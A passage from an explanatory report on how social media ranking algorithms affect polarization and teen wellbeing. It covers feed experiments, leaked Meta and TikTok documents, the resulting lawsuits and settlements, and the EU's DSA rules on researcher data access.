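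Nearly 17,000 people completed the study's first survey, but 9,386 kept the extension for at least a week and only 3,739 answered the last survey, in January 2025. The researchers had hoped for as many as 12,000. People in the treatment groups were no more likely to drop out than the controls, which helps keep the comparison fair, but the smaller sample makes the estimates less precise. The extension ran for about six months, but the algorithms started between early September and late October, so participants had used them for only three or four months by the last survey. The team lists its departures from the plan, which include merging two planned outcomes into one index and not calculating engagement per post because of a software fault.

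### Would a platform accept these feeds?

Stray and colleagues conclude that platforms could reduce polarization without necessarily hurting their business. They report that time spent rose by 0.32 minutes a day on X and fell by 0.37 minutes on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit. These figures nearly match the separate results for the two bridging algorithms, so the pooled table they come from may not cover all five algorithms. A simple average of the five gives a rise of about 0.13 minutes on X and a fall of about 0.29 minutes on Facebook.

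Participants spent only about five and a half minutes a day on Facebook in a desktop browser, so a loss of 0.29 minutes is about 5%. That is ten times the drop in watch time that YouTube saw early in its test of demoting trashy videos, and Facebook would be very unlikely to launch such a change based on an ordinary engagement test. On X, four of the five algorithms increased use, which suggests that X's own ranking was not keeping people on the site as long as it could. But the extension recorded only desktop use, so some of the gain may come from people moving from their phones to their computers.

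### Why the three studies disagree

The three studies used different scales, but their results can be roughly converted. In the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, one SD of the gap in warmth between the two parties was 35 degrees. If re-ranking on X changed only people's feelings about the other party, the 2.1-degree change in Piccardi's study is about 0.06 SD.

| Experiment | Change to the feed | Effect on affective polarization | 95% range |
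|---|---|---|---|
| Gauthier and colleagues | Algorithm on, 7 weeks | 0.00 SD | −0.04 to +0.03 |
| Piccardi and colleagues | Less hostility, 1 week | −0.06 SD | −0.12 to 0.00 |
| Piccardi and colleagues | More hostility, 1 week | +0.07 SD | 0.00 to +0.14 |
| Stray and colleagues | Five new algorithms, 3–4 months | −0.03 SD | −0.05 to 0.00 |

Gauthier's figure combines affective polarization with party loyalty. The studies' results differ less than their headlines suggest, because their ranges overlap. All are compatible with feed changes that move affective polarization by about 0.02 SD in either direction. The 2020 experiments, with ranges of about ±0.03 SD, could easily have missed an effect of that size.

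Piccardi's estimates are probably too high. The team planned its sample to have a 95% chance of detecting a change of 2 degrees, but the final standard error was about 1 degree, which reduced that chance to about 50%. When a study has an even chance of detecting the true effect, random error tends to have inflated the estimates that reach significance.

Differences in design matter too. Piccardi's extension targeted the posts most likely to make people dislike the other side and removed nearly all of them. A chronological feed is a much less targeted change. In 2020 it reduced uncivil posts on Facebook but increased political posts and posts from untrustworthy sources, and these effects may have offset each other.

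The timing of the measurements probably also explains some of the gap. In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, the Twitter study by Milli's team described earlier, people felt 0.17 SD worse about their opponents immediately after reading the algorithm's tweets. Piccardi's participants reported a gain in warmth of 3.2 degrees while scrolling past fewer hostile posts, and 2.1 degrees a day after the experiment ended. The effect Stray's team found after months was smaller still. The studies differ in too many ways to prove that the feelings fade, but the pattern fits research showing that media effects usually do.

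On X, opinions on Trump and Ukraine changed, but feelings about the parties did not. Gauthier and colleagues suggest that party loyalty is too rigid to change within weeks, while opinions on current news are easier to shift. The other two studies did not include policy opinions among their main outcomes, so an algorithm that calmed people down might also have changed their political views without the researchers noticing.

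Stray's team argues that the effects it measured would be larger if a platform adopted the algorithms for everyone, because feeds would change on phones too and creators would have a reason to post more constructively. The point about phones is plausible. The study accepted people who did as little as 30% of their social media use on a computer. If the effect grows in proportion to the share of the feed that changes, full coverage could roughly triple it for those people. On the same assumption, the fall in Facebook use and the worsening of users' experience would also triple.

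## What did leaked documents and lawsuits bring to light?

Researchers who re-rank feeds from outside the platforms can't see what the companies have learned from their own surveys and tests. Some of those findings, including results from randomised experiments the companies never published, have become public since 2021, first through a leak and then through lawsuits.

### The Instagram surveys

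In September 2021 the Wall Street Journal began its "Facebook Files", a series based on documents that Frances Haugen copied before leaving Facebook. (The company renamed itself Meta the next month.) Harvard's Public Interest Tech Lab later put the documents in FBarchive, a searchable archive where anyone can check a quotation against its context.

The documents about Instagram and teenage girls drew the most attention. Hindustan Times' *Meta, YouTube negligence* collects the main figures, which are easy to misquote because most describe only some of the people surveyed.

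| Finding | Share | Share of whom |
|---|---|---|
| Instagram made them feel worse about their bodies | 32% | Teenage girls who already felt bad about their bodies |
| Traced suicidal thoughts to Instagram | 13% in Britain, 6% in the US | Teenagers who reported suicidal thoughts |
| Always or often compared their appearance with others' on Instagram | 48% | Teenage girls, in a survey of more than 50,000 people in ten countries |

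Facebook's staff sometimes described findings about teen girls who felt bad about their bodies as if they applied to all teen girls. A 2019 internal slide claimed that "we make body image issues worse for one in three teen girls". The figure was 32% of the girls who felt bad about their bodies, and the other 68% said that Instagram made no difference or made them feel better. If, hypothetically, half of all girls felt bad about their bodies, that 32% would be 16% of all girls. Facebook replied at the time that only about 1% of all the teenagers in the survey on suicidal thoughts had traced such thoughts to Instagram.

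These questions also ask people to identify a cause, which they can't easily do. A girl knows that she felt worse after an hour on Instagram, but not how she would have felt after an hour of television. She might blame the app because she has heard it blamed in the news. She might also miss a real effect if it is as small as those in the 2020 deactivation experiments.

People can report what happened to them more reliably than they can judge what would have happened otherwise. Arturo Béjar, a former Facebook engineering director who later consulted for Instagram, told a Senate subcommittee in November 2023 about an internal survey that asked users what had happened to them in the past week. One in eight users aged 13 to 15 reported unwanted sexual advances on Instagram. The survey doesn't show how often this happens elsewhere.

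In May 2021, four months before the leak, Instagram's head, Adam Mosseri, said that research suggested the app's effects on teenagers' mental health were "quite small". Later experiments on adults also found small effects on average. Mosseri did not mention that his own researchers had said Instagram's features combined into a "perfect storm", or that they had singled out the Explore page, where an algorithm chooses the posts, as particularly harmful.

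### Warnings about the 2018 ranking change

Haugen's documents also included staff findings on the change to "meaningful social interactions", or MSI, which gave heavy weight to comments and reshares. Hagey and Horwitz reported that Facebook's data scientists had found publishers and political parties shifting their posts towards outrage, because outrage earned comments. In an internal report of April 2019, two researchers relayed one Polish party's estimate that the new algorithm had caused its posts to go from 50% to 80% negative. Staff warned in other memos that misinformation, toxicity and violent content were unusually common among reshared posts.

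The Polish figure is weak evidence of how large the effect was, because it is one party's account of its own behaviour, and a party has good reason to blame Facebook for its negative campaigning. But the warning was about a change in what creators post, which the company's tests on viewers would not have detected.

The documents also describe early tests suggesting that Facebook could reduce false content if it stopped boosting posts it expected long chains of users to reshare. Facebook made this change for civic and health information in spring 2020. Staff proposed extending it because they thought MSI rewarded harmful posts. Zuckerberg was open to testing the idea but would not launch it if it materially reduced MSI, according to notes by an employee who had met him. Lars Backstrom, a Facebook engineering executive, told the Journal that people would find some way to exploit any such optimisation,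 which was why the company had an integrity team.

### TikTok's habit figure

TikTok's internal documents began to emerge in October 2024, when a group of US states sued the company and passages it had wanted to keep secret became readable in Kentucky's complaint. According to OPB's *States probed TikTok for years* (2024), TikTok estimated in one passage that a user forms a habit after 260 videos, and state investigators wrote that an average user "is likely to become addicted" in under 35 minutes.

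The state's figure of 35 minutes assumes that all 260 videos last 8 seconds, the shortest length the investigators mention. At 30 seconds a video, it would take more than two hours. The investigators also used the word "addicted" for what TikTok had called a habit. The document is good evidence that TikTok measured how habits form, but it does not show that people become addicted after one evening on the app.

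Other documents described a tool that lets teenagers limit their screen time. In TikTok's own tests, it cut their use only from about 108.5 minutes a day to 107, or little more than 1%, according to Michigan Public (2024). A project manager described the tool's purpose as "improving public trust in the TikTok platform via media coverage" and added, "Our goal is not to reduce the time spent."

### Project Mercury

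Thousands of families, school districts and states have sued Meta, TikTok, Snap and Google over harm to young people. Discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side must hand over relevant internal documents, has revealed much more in those cases than Haugen did.

In November 2025 lawyers for six school districts filed *Plaintiffs’ Corrected Omnibus Opposition to Defendants’ Motions for Summary Judgment* (2025), a brief arguing that the districts' claims should go to a jury. *Meta Buried ‘Causal’ Evidence of Social Media Harm, Court Filings Allege* (2025), a Reuters story reprinted in Insurance Journal, gives the lawyers' account of a Meta study called Project Mercury. In 2020 Meta's scientists and the survey firm Nielsen measured what happened when people deactivated Facebook. Those who stopped for a week reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison. The plaintiffs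 say Meta then called off further work and internally blamed the result on the "existing media narrative" about the company. One researcher insisted that the study did show a causal effect on social comparison. Another employee compared keeping quiet to tobacco companies hiding what they knew about cigarettes.

Andy Stone, a Meta spokesman, said the company had stopped the study because its method was flawed. He called the filing a set of "cherry-picked quotes and misinformed opinions". The documents themselves were not public when the brief appeared.

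The objection about the media narrative is reasonable, since people who have read that Facebook makes users miserable may report feeling better once they leave. But the published deactivation experiments have the same weakness, and few researchers would reject them for it.

Neither Mercury's sample size nor its effect size has been reported. By the formula used earlier, a study with 200 people in each group can reliably detect only effects of about 0.28 SD or more, over four times the effect the 2020 election project found for Facebook. If Mercury was small, its significant results probably overstated the true effect.

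Reuters also revised its report. In the first version, which The Jakarta Post ran as *Meta shut down internal research into mental health effects of Facebook, Instagram* (2025), the study covered both Facebook and Instagram, and staff had assured Nick Clegg, then Meta's head of global public policy, that its conclusions were valid. The later version refers only to Facebook and leaves Clegg out. The plaintiffs allege that Meta told Congress it could not quantify whether its products harmed teenage girls, even though it had the study's result. Whether Mercury makes that answer misleading depends partly on whether any teenagers took part, which neither version mentions.

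Mercury was shorter than many of the A/B tests that platforms use to approve a feed. By the plaintiffs' account, it found an effect within a week because it measured how people said they felt. A test that measured only engagement would have counted the same experiment as a failure, since people who had deactivated their accounts spent no time on the site.

That same year, Meta also took part in the election project's deactivation experiment, which outside academics published in 2025. Mercury was Meta's own project, and it became public because school districts sued. The published result already supports the claim that leaving Facebook makes people feel slightly better, so Mercury adds little to that claim and more to the case that Meta had unfavourable evidence and did not disclose it.

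### Other research from the same lawsuits

Some later documents came out as trial exhibits. One described Project MYST, a survey of 1,000 teenagers and their parents that Meta ran with the University of Chicago and never published. It found that time limits, supervision and other parental controls had little measurable connection with compulsive use. Because it was a survey and not an experiment, it could have missed a real benefit if parents imposed controls on the children who already used the apps most. The finding still matters because Meta has promoted parental controls as a remedy.

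Meta's lawyers argued that claims about addiction could not be false when the science was uncertain and no standard diagnostic manual listed social media addiction. In June 2026 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers rejected that argument as a reason to end the states' case. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Defendant’s Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) quotes a 2019 presentation saying that "app addiction is common on IG" (Instagram). It also quotes sworn testimony in which Zuckerberg answered yes when asked whether Meta knew that problematic use was a real issue for a meaningful portion of its users.

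A 2023 Instagram presentation in the same order suggests that business metrics can sometimes reveal harm. In a survey, 56% of teenage users said they found it difficult to manage their time on social media, and those who said it interfered with their lives were 2.1 times as likely to delete Instagram. Meta's staff called problematic use "a driver of churn". A long enough test of retention might therefore detect some of this harm, but not among teenagers who struggle and keep using Instagram.

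### A death in the control group

In December 2021 TikTok announced that it was testing ways to avoid showing people clusters of similar videos that could be harmful when watched repeatedly. It did not say that it would withhold this protection from about 10% of its US users (roughly 15 million people) as a control group.

One of them was Chase Nasca, a 16-year-old from Long Island. TikTok put his account in the control group on 25 January 2022, and he died by suicide on 18 February. Carville (2026), in *Senators demand answers from TikTok About ‘depraved’ experiment*, describes a confidential 2023 TikTok report on his account. TikTok had handed over the report in litigation under a court seal. The report said that TikTok's protections against filter bubbles had not taken effect on his account "by design". It called the choice of how many users to leave out "a delicate balance" between keeping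 people safe and being able to tell how the change affected daily active users and other core metrics.

In a letter published by Senator Blackburn's office (2026), two senators cited further figures from press reports on the document. Nasca watched 7,563 videos in his last two weeks, about 540 a day. Sadness, personal struggles and similar themes appeared in 73% of them, and nearly 10% broke TikTok's rules.

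Biometric Update's *TikTok gave children placebo safety controls in undisclosed experiments, New York alleges* points out that these facts do not show that the missing protection caused his death. At the national rate of about 14 suicides per 100,000 people a year, a group of 15 million would have around 175 suicides in a month whatever their feeds contained. Only a comparison between the control group and everyone else could show whether the protection reduced harm. The senators asked for that comparison. According to *Razkrili dokumente*, a Slovenian news report, TikTok declined to give them the document, citing pending court cases.

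The experiment was a holdout of the kind that critics of short tests often ask for, and TikTok has a fair argument for running it. Testing whether a safety feature works requires comparing people who have it with people who don't, and medical trials also withhold treatments. But patients in a medical trial consent, a committee can stop the trial early if one group is doing badly, and the main outcome is usually the patients' health. TikTok included minors in its experiment and did not tell users about it. The published passages on why it kept a control group mention daily use and core metrics but no health outcome.

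The group was also larger than the purpose seems to have required. With 15 million people in the control group and 135 million outside it, the smallest effect that the test could reliably detect was

2.8 × √(1/15,000,000 + 1/135,000,000) ≈ 0.0008 SD

If half of users open the app on a given day, that is a change of about 0.04 percentage points in daily use. With a 1% control group, TikTok would have detected a change of about 0.11 points and protected roughly 13.5 million more people. Biometric Update reports that TikTok's own review recommended making the excluded group much smaller and keeping people in it for shorter periods.

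The Pixel Envy blog post *A TikTok A/B Test Proves It Is Responsible for What Users See* draws another inference from the 90/10 split. A company that gives a change to nearly everyone probably expects to keep it, so the 10% holdout was there to measure the cost. The post raises the question of whether TikTok would have withdrawn the protection if the cost had been high. No public document shows what TikTok would have done.

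On 7 October 2026 a New York court unsealed a complaint describing further tests. In March 2023 TikTok launched Algo Refresh, a button that lets users reset their recommendations. New York alleges that in three experiments that year the company gave some users a version of the button that did nothing, with more than 63,000 placements in all. It alleges that TikTok then compared these users' time spent and advertising revenue with those of users who had the working version. One employee objected that the feature was about user control and that "a placebo group completely conflicts with that". Another defended placebos as a common way to test products.

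A placebo is the cleanest way to separate the effect of a reset from the effect of pressing a button. It also requires misleading people who may have pressed the button because their feed was distressing them. New York alleges that even the working version lasted only 200 videos. A user who watched as much as Nasca did would get through that many in less than half a day. TikTok disputes the state's description of Algo Refresh and says it routinely tests features under real-world conditions.

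### Who selected the evidence

Two groups filtered this material before the public saw it. The companies, which had reason to prefer flattering studies, decided what to publish. Lawyers, journalists and whistleblowers then chose from the rest, and they had reason to prefer damaging studies. A plaintiff's lawyer, for example, would have no reason to quote an internal study with a null result.

If a company ran 20 studies of mood over several years and its product had no effect, each study would have a 2.5% chance of finding a statistically significant harm by luck. The chance of at least one such finding would be 1 − 0.975^20, or about 40%. Lawyers searching the company's files would find that finding. To judge Project Mercury properly, we would need a list of every comparable study that Meta had run. This objection is weaker for Mercury because independent experiments had similar results.

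Stray remarks are even weaker evidence. Gonzalez Rogers's order quotes an employee who wrote that "IG is a drug", but a company with tens of thousands of staff will produce messages like that whether its product is dangerous or merely popular. A judge deciding whether to hold a trial must also read the evidence in favour of the side that opposes ending the case, so her order shows that a jury could have believed the states, but not necessarily that she did.

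The documents are much better evidence of what companies knew and how they made decisions than of how much harm occurred. Executives cannot easily dismiss sworn testimony, or a written rule that a fix may not reduce engagement too much, as one employee's frustration. The randomised tests are also stronger evidence than the quotations that accompany them, because they assigned users at random, regardless of who later publicised the results. But the public has seen only a small part of those results. It knows the direction of the effect in Mercury but not its size, and it has seen nothing on users' welfare from TikTok's holdout.

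### Verdicts

Two juries reached verdicts in the same week of March 2026. In New Mexico, jurors found that Meta had misled consumers about the safety of its platforms for children and ordered it to pay $375 million. According to ConsumerAffairs' *New Mexico court victory puts Meta under mounting legal pressure*, the sum is the maximum penalty of $5,000 for each of 75,000 violations, so it reflects the number of violations rather than the damage done to young people.

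The next day, a Los Angeles jury awarded $6 million to a 20-year-old woman known as KGM, according to KIOS's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026). She had started using YouTube at six and Instagram at eleven. Half of the award was compensatory damages and half was punitive. Meta owed 70%, or $4.2 million, and Google owed the rest. Snap and TikTok had settled with her before the trial.

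Her lawyers argued that features such as infinite scroll, autoplay and notifications were defectively designed. They avoided blaming the posts themselves because Section 230, a 1996 federal law, shields platforms from liability for what their users post. The companies pointed to records of abuse at home and to a therapist who had never noted social media as a factor.

The jury had to decide whether KGM's compulsive use of social media was a "substantial factor" in her problems, not whether social media had created them. It applied the ordinary civil standard of more likely than not. Because the judgement concerns one person, experiments that find small average effects cannot contradict it, and it is weak evidence about the average teenager. The case was a bellwether, a test case meant to guide about 2,000 similar lawsuits, and lawyers choose and fight over such cases for reasons unrelated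 to how typical the plaintiff is.

The Los Angeles judge refused to overturn the verdict (Law360, *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict*), and Meta appealed in July (Bangor Daily News, *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict*, 2026).

In August, the New Mexico judge Bryan Biedscheid ruled in the second phase of that state's case that Meta's platforms were a public nuisance, partly because of addictive algorithms. He ordered the company to pay another $567 million, bringing the total to $942 million. Meta said it would appeal. KANW's *New Mexico attorney general lauds ‘historic’ victory over Meta despite antiquated laws* (2026) reports that Biedscheid repeatedly cited Section 230 and constitutional free speech protections as reasons he could not order changes to the algorithm, infinite scroll or autoplay. In the federal case, Gonzalez Rogers had already limited the states' claims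 about harmful design to appearance filters, tools for limiting time, and Instagram's support for multiple accounts. Courts have therefore done little to directly examine engagement-based ranking, the subject of Haugen's original accusation.

### The August settlement

The states' federal trial against Meta opened in Oakland in August and ended in its second week, the day after Mosseri testified. On 26 August Meta agreed with 52 attorneys general, from US states, territories and the District of Columbia, to pay up to $17.1 billion. It admitted no wrongdoing. Bansal and Hendrix (2026) report in *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* that $12 billion is guaranteed and about $5 billion depends on TikTok, YouTube and Snap accepting equivalent obligations.

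Meta also agreed to change its apps for teenagers. According to WYSO's *Meta, states agree to $17 billion settlement in child safety trial* (2026), the terms include:

- a default limit of two hours a day and a block between midnight and 6 a.m., which only a parent can lift
- no public count of likes on minors' posts
- no cosmetic surgery filters for minors
- an option to switch to a feed that is not personalised

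Only the last item concerns ranking. It may not change much, because it is optional and most people keep the default, as most participants in the X experiment had done. There is also little evidence on how the switch affects mood. It made no detectable difference to adults' mood on X, and nobody has published a comparable test on teenagers.

The settlement could produce that evidence, because it requires Meta to give an independent auditor access to its staff, systems, raw data and internal documents. The auditor can take concerns straight to a committee of up to six attorneys general. Meta must write a plan to correct any material weakness, but the auditor's other recommendations are not binding. The auditor's task is to check whether Meta has carried out the terms, a narrower job than measuring how the feed affects people. Jeff Allen of the Integrity Institute, a non-profit group, told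 Bansal and Hendrix that the states will apparently have to keep the audit reports confidential.

### After the settlement

In October a New Mexico judge ordered Meta to pay $25 billion, by far the largest figure in any of these cases. According to ABC News' *Meta ordered to pay New Mexico $25 billion for deceiving users* (2026), the case concerned privacy and content moderation on Facebook, so it adds nothing to the evidence on youth mental health.

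On 2 November, Snap settled with two teenagers shortly before opening statements in the second Los Angeles trial. Meta, TikTok and YouTube had already settled with them. The first school district chosen for trial had also settled with all the companies, according to *Snapchat settles with two teens during trial* (2026). Each company had its own reasons, and a settlement is not an admission. But settling before a trial also keeps executives off the witness stand and internal documents out of public view, according to The Straits Times' *Snap settles US social media trial days after Meta* (2026).

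## Does access to platform data settle the disputes?

Lawyers and whistleblowers chose which company documents became public. Researchers want to look at the data themselves, and since October 2025 European Union law has let some of them apply for data that platforms don't publish. Whether that would settle the disputes about feeds depends on which data they get.

| Kind of access | What researchers get | A dispute it could settle |
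|---|---|---|
| Public posts | Posts, comments and counts that anyone can see | Whether creators became angrier after a ranking change |
| Private exposure logs | Records of what each user saw and did | Whether recommendations led people to extreme videos |
| The power to randomise | Control over the feeds of randomly chosen users | Whether ranking affects mood or politics |
| The archive of past experiments | Results of tests the platform has already run | How often short tests approve harmful changes |

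Researchers could use public posts alone to test the Polish party's claim that Facebook's 2018 ranking change made its posts more negative. They could score the posts of hundreds of parties before and after the change and compare them with the same parties' posts on other platforms. But public counts mostly record reactions to a post, so researchers learn little about who saw it.

YouTube's exposure logs from before its 2019 changes would show whether viewers first reached extremist channels through recommendations or from elsewhere, which can't be determined from 2020 browsing records. But the logs would not show whether the videos changed anyone's views. Comparing heavy users with light users can give misleading estimates of such effects, and in the 2020 election project those estimates sometimes had the wrong sign.

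Researchers need to change feeds at random to measure cause and effect, such as whether ranking affects teenagers' mood, or whether the effect grows when a whole group of friends gets the new feed. But a new experiment on existing users starts after years of exposure, and a slow effect takes as long to appear for academics as for the company.

The archive of past experiments bears most directly on whether short engagement tests hid harm. It would show how often longer tests overturned short ones, and how many studies besides Project Mercury went unpublished. Some long holdouts may still be running, and these could produce new evidence. Suppose a platform with a billion users has kept 0.1% of them, a million people, on an unranked feed since the day they joined. Lingering effects of the ranked feed could not distort their results, because they never had it. By the formula used earlier, detecting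 a mood difference of 0.03 SD takes about 17,800 survey answers in each group, and a million people would supply 20,000 even if only one in fifty replied. The platform would have to invite people who had since quit, or it would miss those the feed drove away.

Past tests could also show whether launches that raise engagement tend to lower mood. Under the earlier assumptions, a typical change affects mood by 0.001 SD, and effects on mood and engagement have a correlation of −0.3. A test with 20,000 mood surveys in each group has a standard error of 0.01 SD, ten times the typical effect, so its result is nearly all noise. Across many tests, this noise shrinks the observed correlation to about −0.03. Detecting that takes roughly (2.8 / 0.03)² ≈ 8,700 tests, and a large platform runs at least 10,000 a year. Analysts would need to take the engagement figures from users who did not answer the survey,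 because a group that by chance contained more cheerful, active people would otherwise create a false link. This analysis is impossible if the platform never asked users about their mood.

### Tools that researchers had and lost

*DSA Article 40 Data Access Frequently Asked Questions* (2025), a guide from Ireland's media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, notes that before the EU legislated, researchers depended on the data platforms chose to share. This voluntary access was often unreliable or short-lived.

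In 2018 the public learned that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had obtained data on up to 87 million Facebook users from an academic's app. That year the political scientist Gary King and the law professor Nate Persily founded Social Science One to arrange safer access for researchers. Its main product was a dataset of links that Facebook users viewed and shared. Facebook added random noise to the counts to hide what any one person had done. The noise matters little for popular links but can be larger than the true count for links with few views. If the typical error were 2,000 views (an invented figure), a count of a million would be off by only 0.2%, but a count of 1,000 would be useless.

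Facebook disclosed the noise, but the dataset also had an error that the company had not noticed. In 2021 an Italian researcher found that the dataset's figures did not match a report Facebook had published. The New York Times reported that the data left out about half of Facebook's US users, those who engaged too little with political pages for the company to classify their politics. Studies of Americans that relied on the dataset had therefore covered only the more politically engaged half.

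New York University's Ad Observatory tried to study how campaigns targeted people on Facebook without depending on the company for data. Volunteers installed a browser extension that copied the adverts Facebook showed them. In August 2021 Facebook disabled the researchers' accounts. It said that the extension endangered users' privacy and that a settlement with the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer regulator, obliged the company to act. The regulator replied that the settlement did not require this.

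Twitter, now X, had been the easiest large platform to study because academics could download public posts free through its API, an interface for automated data requests. It ended free access in 2023, after Elon Musk bought the company. Marsh and Seiling (2026) explain in *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40* that the access X later offered researchers matched a tier that anyone could buy for $5,000 or more a month.

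Meta closed CrowdTangle in mid-August 2024, less than three months before the US presidential election. Journalists and researchers had used it to follow how public posts spread on Facebook and Instagram. Its replacement, the Meta Content Library, includes view counts, which CrowdTangle did not. But users must apply for access and do much of their analysis inside a controlled environment, and Meta excluded commercial newsrooms. TikTok offers a research API, which Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026) describe in *If at first you don't succeed* as "mysteriously incomplete and buggy".

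### Independence by permission

The 2020 election project gave researchers far deeper access than any of these tools. They could use private exposure data, and Meta randomly assigned some people to altered feeds for the study. King and Persily recommended the project's academic leaders, Talia Jomini Stroud and Joshua Tucker, to Meta, according to the Annenberg School for Communication's *Annenberg Faculty and Alumni Lead Efforts*.

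Michael Wagner, the project's independent observer, published his assessment in *Science* alongside the first papers. In a passage quoted in Tech Policy Press' *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership*, he called the work trustworthy but wrote that it should not be a model for future projects because the academics had "independence by permission from Meta". He found that Meta had mostly kept its promises, according to a news report collected in the University of Wisconsin-Madison's *How Facebook does (and doesn’t) shape political views*. He objected that Meta could shape the project without breaking those promises.

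As an example, he said that Meta's researchers expected the feed experiments to show no big effects and pushed to finish those papers first. In another report in the university's collection, *Does social media polarize voters?*, Wagner says this could be read as an attempt to attract attention with findings that weakened the case for regulation. The experiments were indeed among the first four papers, published in 2023. The deactivation results, which included signs of a political effect and a small gain in mood, followed in 2024 and 2025. The order may have had innocent causes, but by then many news outlets had already run headlines clearing Facebook.

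Project members answered that the terms, which they had set in advance, protected them from interference by Meta. Times Higher Education's *Is Facebook election project a model for research on big tech?* (2023) reports that some of them praised the value of the data but, like Wagner, warned against basing later collaborations on the same arrangement.

Both positions are reasonable. The academics controlled the analysis of each experiment, but Meta controlled whether there would be any experiments. Wagner also warned that outsiders don't know what information about a company's systems they are missing. The dispute over the emergency ranking measures is an example, because Bagchi and colleagues found signs of the measures in a different Meta dataset after publication. A dated list of every ranking change Meta made that autumn would have let the project report the measures from the start.

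With this access, researchers established that three months of a different feed barely changed the political attitudes of existing American users. The project's experiments could not measure the effect of the preceding years, which remained in dispute. Researchers working without Meta's help have since found small political effects, but their samples were small or selected.

### What European law requires

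The Digital Services Act (DSA), a 2022 EU law, makes access to platform data a legal duty instead of leaving it to the platforms' permission. Its strictest rules apply to platforms and search engines that at least 10% of the EU's population, or about 45 million people, use each month. By September 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, had designated about 25 of them, including ChatGPT, added in August as a search engine. The Commission can fine them up to 6% of worldwide annual turnover (Peers 2026, *Digital Services Act*).

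Article 40 of the law gives researchers two routes to platform data. Under Article 40(12), in force since 2023, platforms must give eligible researchers access to publicly visible data without undue delay. Researchers at non-profit organisations can use this route, and the platforms judge the applications.

Article 40(4) covers data that the public can't see, and regulators judge the applications. It took full effect in October 2025, after the Commission adopted a delegated act (a set of detailed rules) on 2 July. Seiling, Ohme and colleagues (2025), in *Time To Deliver*, called it the last missing piece. Applicants must belong to a research institution, study "systemic risks" in the EU and publish their results free of charge, according to the European Commission's *FAQs DSA data access for researchers* (2025). They must also be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding,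 protect the data and request only the data they need. Systemic risks include harm to elections, minors and mental wellbeing, so the disputes over polarization and mood both qualify.

Matheson's *Article 40(4) Of The Digital Services Act*, a 2026 briefing by an Irish law firm, sets out the procedure:

1. The researcher applies to the regulator in her own country or in the country where the platform has its EU base.
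2. Her own regulator, if she starts there, writes a preliminary opinion and forwards the application.
3. The regulator in the platform's country decides. For most large platforms this is Ireland's Coimisiún na Meán.
4. If it approves, it sends the platform a "reasoned request" for the data.
5. The platform hands over the data or asks for changes, and mediation may follow.
6. The regulator monitors the project and can withdraw access.

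A platform has 15 days to ask the regulator to amend a data request, and it can do so on only two grounds: it does not have the data, or sharing them would create significant vulnerabilities in its security or in the protection of confidential information, especially trade secrets. It must then propose another way to meet the request. It can also challenge the request in court.

The EU's Digital Services Act covers exposure logs, and it may also cover platforms' archives of past experiments. The media scholar Bruns (2026) notes in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU’s Digital Services Act*, his summary of a talk by Katrin Weller of the German research institute GESIS, that researchers asked for platforms' A/B test data. The introductory text of the delegated act lists the results of such tests as an example of data researchers may request. But Article 40 doesn't let anyone force a platform to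 run a new experiment, and a company that never measured users' mood can truthfully reply that it has no such data.

### Enforcement against X, Meta and TikTok

The Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025, in its first finding of a breach of the DSA. One of the three violations was obstructing researchers' access to public data. The Commission found that X accepted only 4.7% of researchers' requests.

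The Commission's reasoning will matter for other platforms. X had rejected applicants who couldn't prove that they would use the data only to study systemic risks. According to *Datenzugang ist kein Plattformprivileg, sondern ein Recht* (2026), an article on the German site netzpolitik.org, the Commission answered that researchers need not prove that the data could serve only that purpose. It also treated a wait of more than two months as undue delay, and held that eligible researchers may scrape public posts (collect them automatically from the site) without asking first.

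Researchers can also go to court. On 17 February 2026 a Berlin court ordered X to give Democracy Reporting International, a non-profit group, free access to its data without quotas until the end of June so that it could study the Hungarian elections. The group had lost an earlier case because it waited too long to sue. *How Researchers Won a Legal Fight to Access X's Data* (Alvarado Rincón, Ruf and Bering, 2026) takes the ruling to mean that researchers can sue in their own countries.

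In July the Commission accepted X's plan to provide free data access, speed up vetting and stop prohibiting eligible researchers from scraping. The EU board of national regulators had found the plan insufficient, according to The Brussels Times' *EU accepts X's overhaul plan but flags critical gaps in compliance*. X got six months to carry out the plan, followed by an external audit. In *X's Data Access Remedies*, Samuel (2026) doubts that the change will last and cites a tracker of applications showing that no researcher had obtained direct access from X.

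In October 2025, the Commission preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had made it burdensome for researchers to get public data. Thirteen months later, it accepted commitments from Meta on how users report illegal posts and appeal moderation decisions, but these do not cover researchers' access. A separate inquiry into the lack of a tool for monitoring elections in real time since CrowdTangle closed was continuing, according to The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation*.

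TikTok's record on approvals looks much better than X's. According to a talk that Bruns summarised in March 2026, TikTok had approved about three quarters of the applications it received. But Goanta and Iamnitchi complained that the data were incomplete, which makes an approval less useful.

### How the first requests fared

National regulators had received 49 applications for private data by 19 May 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). In mid-September, more than ten months after the application portal opened, Weller said that the regulators had not yet approved any.

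Goanta and Iamnitchi describe how their application for data failed. Their team at two Dutch universities wanted to know whether paid influencers and live streams on TikTok had unfairly boosted candidates in Romania's 2024 presidential election. They asked for data such as user reports and TikTok's internal moderation guidelines. They applied on the day the portal opened, and Ireland's regulator rejected the request in February 2026 because it failed five of the seven conditions. The regulator did not even accept that they were university researchers, because they had sent documents in a language that is not official in Ireland.

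They blame themselves for much of this, including for applying before the Irish regulator had published its guidance. They advise others to treat an application as a legal procedure and to involve the university's lawyers and its data protection and security officers from the start. A small team can't easily do that, and a study of several platforms needs a separate application for each.

Researchers also struggle to know what to ask for. Platforms must publish catalogues of their data, but Weller called those published so far underdeveloped and superficial. A researcher who wants data from a particular experiment has to know, or guess, that the company ran it. Anyone asking for all of a platform's tests has to persuade a regulator that the request is proportionate.

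### The platforms' case

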